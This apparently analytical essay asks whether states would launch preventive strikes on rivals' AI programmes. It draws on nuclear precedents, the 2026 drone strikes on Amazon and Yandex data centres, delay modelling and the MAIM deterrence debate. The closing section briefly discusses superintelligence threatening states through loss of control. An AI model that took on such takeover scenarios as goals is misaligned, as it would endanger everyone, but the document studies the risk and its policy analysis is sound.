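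Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than they did before. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that American agencies believe Mojtaba Khamenei is more interested in acquiring one than his father, whom he succeeded as supreme leader. In July the agencies also judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). It is too early to conclude that Iran will follow Iraq's path after 1981, but Iran has a stronger motive than Iraq had and a far more advanced programme.

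Before June 2025, inspectors regularly measured Iran's enriched uranium. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran for access to the bombed sites and accusing it of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). In the bargaining models, a government attacks once it thinks a hidden programme is likely enough. A strike that ends inspections makes that suspicion harder to dispel, so it can make another strike more likely.

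### When is preventive force legal?

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally, but many others also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually start from the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces crossed into the United States to destroy the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

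A reactor that might produce material for a bomb several years later does not meet that standard. Israel argued that the raid on Osirak was self-defence, but on 19 June 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and to compensation, but it imposed no sanctions, and Israel never paid.

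Members of the IAEA later went further and resolved that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter. An attacker can answer that its target wasn't peaceful. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, and it could veto any resolution to the contrary. Some governments stretch the definition of an imminent threat to include one that they have a last chance to stop. Most international lawyers reject this reading, which would permit many preventive attacks.

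The law probably affects how governments justify an attack more than whether they carry it out, though it can still matter if allies refuse the use of their bases or airspace. The permanent members of the Security Council, which are the states most likely to fight over advanced AI, don't need to fear its sanctions.

### What separates attack from restraint?

States have attacked nuclear sites more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Many of these attacks came during wars that began for other reasons. For example, the Allies attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s.

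Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed when states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear sites between 1941 and 2000. They found that a state was more likely to do so if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. They found no evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences.

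Other researchers have reproduced the estimated effect of earlier violent conflict from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but the estimate still rests on a small number of attacks. The record of abandoned plans also has a selection problem, because when retaliation would plainly be disastrous, officials may never consider a strike seriously enough to leave a record of it.

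Research on what attacks achieve has few cases to draw on, and much of the early work relied on Osirak alone. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) looked at the wider record in *Attacking the Atom*. They found that some attacks had delayed a programme but doubted that attackers could easily repeat those successes. In several cases the target was also losing a war, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bombing from the effect of defeat.

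North Korea is the clearest case in which fear of retaliation seems to have mattered. In the spring of 1994 it removed fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The American defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and aircraft. He expected the strike to work but thought it would probably start a war. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. South Korea's president opposed a strike.

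The Clinton administration prepared to seek sanctions and send more troops instead. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and helped open the way for an agreement that froze plutonium production at Yongbyon until late 2002. The freeze lasted longer than Johnson had expected the effects of a strike on China to last. But North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment during the freeze, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

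In 1981 Iraq was already at war with Iran, a larger neighbour, and in 2007 Syria had little hope of winning a fight with Israel. Neither could do anything like the damage that North Korea could do to Seoul. Iran is a partial exception. Israel and the United States avoided attacking it directly for two decades, partly because of its missiles and allies. They struck in 2025, after its allies and air defences had become much weaker. They attacked again in 2026, although Iran could still hit American bases and close the Strait of Hormuz, and its retaliation did much more damage than in 2025. The attackers may have relied too much on their experience of the previous year.

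The ability to retaliate therefore makes an attack less attractive but does not guarantee safety, because a government that fears the programme enough may accept retaliation or underestimate it. Fuhrmann and Kreps are probably right that the perceived threat determines which programmes a state considers attacking. The cases suggest that whether it goes ahead depends more on the retaliation it expects and its chances of finding and destroying the important sites.

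The threat of nuclear retaliation seems to be a much stronger deterrent. No state has launched a preventive attack on the nuclear programme of a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union considered one in 1969. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, but an American-led coalition was already attacking Iraq, which wanted to draw Israel into the war. None of these cases is a real precedent for an American strike on Chinese data centres or a Chinese strike on American ones.

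## Could an attack halt a rival's AI programme, and for how long?

An attack could probably delay a rival's AI programme by months or a few years, but would be unlikely to stop it for good. Large data centres are easier to find and hit than most nuclear sites, and the chips inside them are hard to replace. But a trained model is easy to copy, and most of the people who know how to build the next one would survive.

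### AI and nuclear programmes as targets

Most data centres stand above ground and are hard to conceal, unlike the reactor Syria built in secret at al-Kibar or the Fordow plant Iran put under a mountain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those that train the most advanced models can be far larger. The original plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles. Such sites are difficult to defend and take a lot of money and labour to rebuild.

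The key material of a nuclear programme is also much easier to hide than AI chips. Enough enriched uranium for a bomb fits into a few cylinders the size of scuba tanks, while the chips for a large training run fill buildings and use a lot of electricity.

A trained AI model, however, is much harder to destroy. Each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a model's owner can copy its files to another building or country. If missiles destroyed every chip in a data centre, an owner with a backup elsewhere would still have the model, but would have less computing capacity and so could run fewer copies of it.

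Know-how would survive an attack too. Iraq's engineers kept theirs after 1981, but AI knowledge is spread across many competing companies and universities, and researchers publish much of it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state could rebuild its data centres, move training to surviving ones, spread it over many sites or put it underground. They also think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A state that had lost much of its capacity might recover some ground by stealing one.

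Gaining new knowledge may depend more on chips as AI does more of the research. AI companies test ideas by running experiments on their chips, and they increasingly design those experiments with AI systems, which also run on chips. Destroying the chips would then slow the growth of knowledge but could not erase what the companies had already learned.

Few people would notice if an enrichment plant stopped working, but many of the data centres that run AI also run payments, websites and delivery services. Attacking them would harm people who have nothing to do with the AI programme, which might make some governments more reluctant to attack. The attacked country would also have a reserve, because its government could move chips from serving customers to AI research.

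### Iran's attacks on Amazon

In 2026 Iranian and Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to large cloud providers. These strikes are the best direct evidence of how much damage such attacks do and how quickly the owners recover, although none was an attempt to stop a rival from reaching AGI.

In early March, just after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. The company said that drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and in some cases water from fire suppression caused more damage. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

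Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Fortune reports that the military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes it as highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the data centres in the Emirates. Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf with fair precision, and an Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" including several American technology companies. Iran thus treated the data centres as part of its enemy's war effort, and nothing in its statements suggests that it hoped to slow American progress in AI.

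The Guard later claimed more attacks. In April it said it had struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, but IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* reports that this could not be independently verified. On another occasion it said it had destroyed the core of Amazon's Bahrain site in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. Amazon had not confirmed the claim when w.media published *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

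Amazon published its findings on 15 September. It could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

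The backups therefore mattered more to customers than the buildings did. The strikes also took out only a small part of Amazon's total capacity. The company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. It had unveiled a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September announcement.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that the attacks shut down two of the three completely and damaged the third. Ukraine called the attacks a response to Russian strikes on its own data centres. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes them as part of a wider campaign to weaken the Russian economy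 by hitting infrastructure that the country's largest businesses depend on.

Many of the people affected had no connection with AI or the war. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes users who could not access their money and failures in blood sugar monitoring services for people with diabetes. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. Drones also hit sites belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte. Experts quoted in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

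Yandex restored its services much faster than that. By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, every service's key functions were working again, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In November the company said it had recovered 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. By 2 December Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its Disk storage service, Vedomosti reported.

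The attacked sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which train its AI models. In mid-October the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the supercomputers run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three were undamaged, that it had moved them to safer places and that they would resume training once back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). If so, the drones knocked out a large part of Russia's internet without destroying its best-known AI machines. Even losing them would hardly have affected the race for AGI, since a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

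Yandex probably recovered faster than Amazon's Gulf operation because it had other data centres in the country and nowhere outside it to send its customers. Amazon could serve its customers from other regions, and any equipment it installed in the Gulf would still have been within Iran's reach. Both attackers were close to their targets, so we can't infer from either war how many drones or missiles would get through to data centres across the Pacific.

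### Destroying chips and stopping their supply

A country that is building computing capacity quickly can lose most of its chips and still recover soon. Suppose its capacity doubles every year and stands at 100 units when an attack destroys 90% of it. The chip factories are intact and still deliver 100 new units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Now suppose instead that the data centres survive but no new chips arrive for two years, after which deliveries resume where they left off.

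| Years after the attack | No attack | 90% of chips lost | Behind by | No new chips for two years | Behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 months | 100 | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 4 months | 100 | 24 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 2 months | 200 | 24 months |

The "behind by" columns show how much earlier the country would have reached the same capacity without the attack. After losing 90% of its chips, the country has nearly caught up within three years, because most of the chips it owns by then were made after the attack. If its chip supply is interrupted instead, the country stays behind by the length of the interruption. The table leaves out research the country could not do while short of chips, so it somewhat understates the damage in both cases.

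### A model of the delay

A quantitative model from 2026 applies this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing capacity adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The model combines forecasts of chip supply with a model of algorithmic progress. It then removes part of a country's compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the level assumed to be enough for superintelligence. In the model, China has about 9% of the world's compute at the time of an attack, down from an estimated 14%, on the assumption that imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips become harder.

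In the model, a single attack that destroys between 50% and 90% of a country's installed compute has very little effect on the date of superintelligence. Stopping chip production can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early, because the defender already has most of the chips it needs once the first very powerful models exist. Doing both at once adds little to the maximum delay, but the delay shrinks less if the attack comes late. The delays are much longer if the attacker also destroys 90% of all new compute every month for as long as the contest lasts. Overall, the model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

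A government can offset much of this by concentrating the surviving compute in one company. The model assumes that it could give nine-tenths of that compute to the leading company, which would stop serving customers and use everything for AI research. Suppose that company had 25% of the country's compute before the attack. If the attack destroys 60%, the company gets nine-tenths of the remaining 40%, or 36% of the original total, which is more than it started with. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72% of the country's compute to leave the company with less than it had before. In the model, concentration nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After a smaller attack on the chip supply alone, the leading company can even have more compute than if nobody had attacked.

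These estimates depend on forecasts, and most of all on the assumption that AI will speed up algorithmic progress so much that a state with few chips can still advance quickly. If that assumption is wrong, losing chips would set the rival back for longer. But the rival's lead would also be less likely to compound, so the attacker would have had less reason to strike.

The model also assumes that the defender pays whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. Private investors might refuse to put billions into buildings that a foreign air force has just bombed. The cost of insuring assets in the Gulf has risen since the Iranian strikes, and the Stargate project is reportedly under review. The delay could be longer than in the model unless the government took over the cost. The model covers only attacks on compute, not cyberattacks, sanctions or the loss of key researchers.

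The American lead over China offers a rough check on how long an attack would set a rival back. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute in late 2025, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. Destroying 90% of a country's chips is also a tenfold reduction, so by this measure it should set the country back one or two years at most, and less if new chips soon arrive. The actual lead may be smaller than the difference in compute suggests. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three, although the United States has restricted China's access to chips.

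The comparison with export controls is imperfect, because China could still buy, smuggle or rent some chips and learn from more advanced American models. A leader that lost its chips in an attack would have less to copy. But China's experience is the best available evidence of how a large shortage of compute affects a capable AI industry, and it suggests that the one-to-five-year range is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the delay from a single attack on data centres.

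### Could either side hit enough targets?

The strike model assumes a share of compute destroyed without estimating whether an air force could destroy that much. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the United States or China could destroy nearly enough of the other's compute. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is one of the objections to MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage.

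The model's own count is lower, at several dozen sites for an attack on both data centres and chip production. But that figure is conservative, and one site may contain several targets, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Both imply a large air campaign against a nuclear power, far bigger than Israel's limited strike on Osirak, and the attacker could not expect its rival to treat it as a minor incident.

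Mazarr does not show in detail why conventional weapons would fall short, and what they could achieve may change. Companies have been putting most new chips into ever larger clusters, which reduces the number of sites an attacker would need to hit. China may go further. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, it will probably build clusters of more than 100,000 chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. Concentrating chips speeds up a programme but also makes it easier to attack. A government that expected an attack could spread the chips out again, though this would make the programme less efficient.

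An attack would also be harder for China than for the United States. China would need to hit significantly more targets, with forces less able to operate far from home, and according to the strike model's analysis, a Chinese attack would be almost infeasible. The United States could reach China more easily, but for now it has less reason to attack because it already has much more compute.

### Taiwan

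Both countries depend, to different degrees, on factories in Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the world's best chips with equipment from the United States and its allies, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. American rules have restricted its sales to China since 2022. The few factories that can make and package the most advanced chips will supply nearly all the compute that either country adds in the next few years.

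A war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore slow AI more than the loss of most existing data centres. It would hurt the United States more than China at first, because TSMC mainly supplies American companies and China has its own chipmaker, SMIC. But China's AI industry still depends heavily on chips designed by the American company Nvidia, whether imported legally or smuggled, so Chinese leaders who tried to slow the United States this way would also cut off most of their own supply of those chips.

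The United States would also keep the chips it already had. If a blockade alarmed the American government into giving them to one company, China might speed up the project it wanted to stop. A blockade would be most effective while advanced AI was still several years away, but Chinese leaders would then have the least evidence that they needed one. In the bargaining models, a state prefers to wait until the threat looks real. But waiting would lose most of the blockade's benefit, because American companies would keep installing chips.

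China claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, but a war over sovereignty would also slow both the American and Chinese AI programmes. A Chinese government that already leaned towards using force might count this delay as an additional advantage, especially if it believed the American lead was about to compound. A government with no other reason to fight over Taiwan would be accepting very heavy losses to gain a few years.

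### What the delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on what happens to the attacker's own programme. Suppose the leader will reach some decisive level of AI in 12 months and its rival in 18. If the rival attacks and delays the leader by a year, the leader needs 24 months and the rival is six months ahead. If the leader retaliates and delays the rival by a year, the rival needs 30 months and the leader is again six months ahead. Both sides have lost a year, and a third country may have caught up.

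China would probably do worse than this, because it has fewer chips and more trouble replacing them. The United States might keep or widen its lead in such an exchange, but it would have started a war to protect a lead it already had. An attack makes most sense for a state that can shield its own programme from retaliation, or for one that has no important programme to lose. A nuclear-armed state of the second kind might threaten both leaders' programmes to gain time for negotiation.

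A permanent stalemate would require the attacker to keep destroying new data centres for years. Even then, the defender could keep improving its algorithms on its remaining chips. A campaign of that length would amount to open war, and an attacker prepared to fight one would probably have wider aims than stopping an AI programme.

An attack would also make the months or years it gained harder to use well. If the attacker wanted time to negotiate limits on AI, the government it had just bombed would have good reason to distrust any promise it made. If it wanted time to make AI safer, the victim might put its own programme under military control and try to make up the lost time. Iraq reacted to the Osirak raid by building a larger and more secret nuclear programme, and the data-centre strikes of 2026 have already caused smaller adjustments of the same kind. One is Yandex's relocation of its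 supercomputers, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. If a rival moved its AI programme underground after an attack, the programme would be harder to hit again and its progress would be harder to follow.

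## Would a rival see a decisive AI lead coming in time?

Outsiders can find an AI programme much more easily than they can judge how advanced it is, so a government may not recognise the narrow period in which a preventive attack could work. It may bomb data centres that were only running a cloud service, or wait while its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage.

### What outsiders can see

A data centre's power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes how the group estimates the compute of five leading developers, all of them American, from the companies' statements about power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own studies of data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a rival would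 be unlikely to miss construction on that scale.

A rival would find it harder to tell what the chips are being used for. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud providers, which also serve other customers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI warns that its estimates of individual developers' compute use are more tentative than its usual data. Even a precise total would not show what a developer used the compute for. Epoch AI also found that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

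Rivals can test released models and read published research, but without spies they can't see new algorithms, models that a company uses only internally, or how much of its research AI now does. The last matters most for a compounding lead. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see inside AI companies and proposes to publish AI's share of its research, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its compute.

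METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The facts that would let a rival judge the danger would therefore also help it catch up.

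The evidence was hard to interpret even from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times as fast. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find the evidence at least as hard to interpret.

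### The observability problem

MAIM, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, works only if states can recognise a rival's bid for AI dominance. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, and gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress if the decisive advance is a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Observers could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to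 superintelligence.

Progress may also be too fast for a rival to follow. If a breakthrough took days, a rival might have no time to confirm it, and each side might attack early because it expected the other to do the same. A rival would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some spread over many sites. Chinese companies release more of their models openly but would be harder for American spies to infiltrate.

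Finally, Arnold argues that spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who checks how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the means to build it, and the rival can't easily tell which the agent came to do. States would respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information to make their programmes look less advanced than they are.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They agree that poor visibility could drive states to escalate early or by mistake. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but they concede Arnold's point about what rivals can see.

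Some of their more specific answers are stronger than others. On speed, they cite projections that AI doing its own research would need months or years, not days, to produce superintelligence. That would leave time to act, although a government would still have to notice when the process began. On the number of sites, they argue that frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. On espionage, they note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway, and expect inspections and other forms of verification to supplement this eventually.

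Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have the most trouble deciding what to measure. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, but a rival can't see that from a satellite, because the same buildings would use about the same power if human researchers were directing the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can work without a precise line. That may be true of the state being deterred, but the state doing the deterring still has to decide when to strike.

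### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear sites with Fuhrmann, sees the danger in the period before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone" in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). States in this zone don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, and she thinks this uncertainty causes more miscalculation than capability does. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. Faster progress would shorten it, provided that rivals could follow that progress. AGI might then help governments foresee how an opponent would interpret their moves.

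The argument depends on how much risk each year carries. If each year of uncertainty carries a 2% chance of war, the total risk is about 18% over ten years and 10% over five. But if doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the yearly risk, the shorter period is more dangerous. Powell's bargaining model gives a reason to fear this, because a faster shift in power leaves less time for concessions. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Kreps, adds that competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

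Kreps's historical example also raises a doubt, because the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty. The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 came more than a decade after the first Soviet bomb.

Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that rivals would be able to observe test results and the scale of training. Progress has been much faster than that and has not become easier to follow. METR described both trends in the title of its November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kreps recommended speed, which transparency was supposed to make safe, but so far there has not been much transparency.

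### What training compute reveals

Until recently, the size of a training run was a reasonable guide to how capable the model would be. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that this worked while initial training on large amounts of text took 90 to 99% of the training compute. Developers now get large gains from other methods, such as training on AI-generated data.

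In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York use that figure to define frontier models in their AI laws, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Public estimates of training compute had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, responded in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, by roughly halving his estimate of the number of chips Anthropic had used for one group of models. He also pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, because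 the claim covers only "most" of the models.

An earlier correction came in early 2025, when Anthropic contacted a writer to say that its Sonnet 3.7 model fell below the same level (Willison 2025). In both cases outsiders overestimated how much compute the company needed, much as American officials had with DeepSeek. A government that waited for an enormous training run before becoming alarmed could therefore react too late.

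To see how a worse indicator affects a government's suspicion, suppose the government watches for very large training runs, which 30% of harmless programmes also have. These runs appear in 90% of dangerous programmes if the indicator is good, but in only 50% if it is poor, because some dangerous programmes manage with less compute. If the government initially thinks a programme has a 5% chance of being dangerous, seeing a large run under the good indicator raises that to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.285), or 14%. The table gives the resulting probability in each case.

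| Initial suspicion | Good indicator, run seen | Good indicator, no run seen | Poor indicator, run seen | Poor indicator, no run seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 43% | 3% | 29% | 15% |

In the earlier bargaining example, a government that would lose one period's prize by going to war attacked when it thought a hidden programme was more than 11% likely. With the good indicator, both governments in the table attack only if they see a large run. With the poor one, the suspicious government attacks and the relaxed one doesn't, whether or not they see a run. Worse information thus makes governments rely on what they already believed. If the losses from war were four times as large, the threshold would be 44% and neither government would attack in any of these cases.

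A rival can still learn something about a coming AI lead from compute. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026) makes a stronger case in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If so, a rival would learn more from a company's total research compute than from its largest training run.

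### Models that outsiders cannot test

Kaplan also disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that they scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic therefore had a better model in September than any that outsiders could test in early December.

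The internal scores rose by 10.5 points in three months, so the November model's margin of 6.9 points equals about two months of progress at that rate. Asia Society put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months. The hidden part of the American lead may therefore be almost as large as the visible part, unless Chinese companies are holding back models too.

A two-month delay in a rival's information would matter little if the leader's progress were steady, but it could hide most of a compounding lead. In the earlier example of a leader that doubles its capability every six months, the rival would see a capability of 2.9 in month 11.25, when the true figure was 3.7. If the leader's doubling times kept halving, the rival would see about 4.5 when the true figure was 16.

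### The cryptography discoveries

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have not named the algorithms affected.

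Most of the world learned that AI models had found encryption flaws when US agencies issued a warning on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, while three agencies said in a joint notice the same day that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Even governments that read every official statement could not have been sure how serious the threat was.

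A rival would worry that a capability useful for espionage came out of models it could not test, and that no new building or product revealed it. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what else these models have found. Because the companies are keeping the dates secret, the rival also can't work out how long the United States had the knowledge or whether its agencies used it.

The same case suggests that such a lead may be short. Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. They warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". But both companies are American and near the frontier, so the short gap between them is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese company could do the same.

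The lead also loses its value as others repair their systems. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. Because the warning was public, rivals also learned that they should switch. A government that wanted above all to exploit the discoveries would have had good reason to keep them secret.

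### Acting on suspicion

In Debs and Monteiro's model, only hidden build-ups lead to war. An AI programme is hidden in an unusual way, because outsiders can see its data centres but would struggle to tell whether it is dangerous. Every large AI industry has data centres, and most of the evidence that would distinguish a dangerous programme from a harmless one is inside the companies.

Much of this secrecy is commercial. Companies hide algorithms from one another, and would do so even if no foreign government were watching. But to an intelligence agency, this looks much like a state concealing a bid for dominance, especially when companies report their discoveries to their own government first. The rival could then wrongly suspect that the government had ordered the work.

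A complete surprise still seems unlikely. The companies say openly that they want AI to speed up AI research, and METR's main conclusions were public within weeks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the narrower assumption that great powers would identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives, and the evidence from 2026 supports that doubt. A rival would probably know that a lead was growing but could easily misjudge its size by several months.

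The United States is currently ahead and, according to Arnold, easier to spy on than China, so China is less likely to be caught by surprise. That may be changing, because Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models after the cryptography discoveries. This makes the models harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for Chinese intelligence to find out that a feared breakthrough has not happened.

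## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the fear behind preventive attacks could become a source of stability. If every great power knew that its rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none would have much reason to make one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance of nuclear threats between the superpowers. The threat might persuade a cautious government to slow down, but it would probably not stop a determined one, because sabotage is likely only to delay a large AI programme and the saboteur would risk a war.

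### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to disable a rival's AI project early if it comes close to superintelligence, because the states' survival would be in danger whether or not the rival kept control. A rival that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI itself may threaten everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics in September 2025, add that even the rival's allies would be alarmed, because a loss of control would endanger them too.

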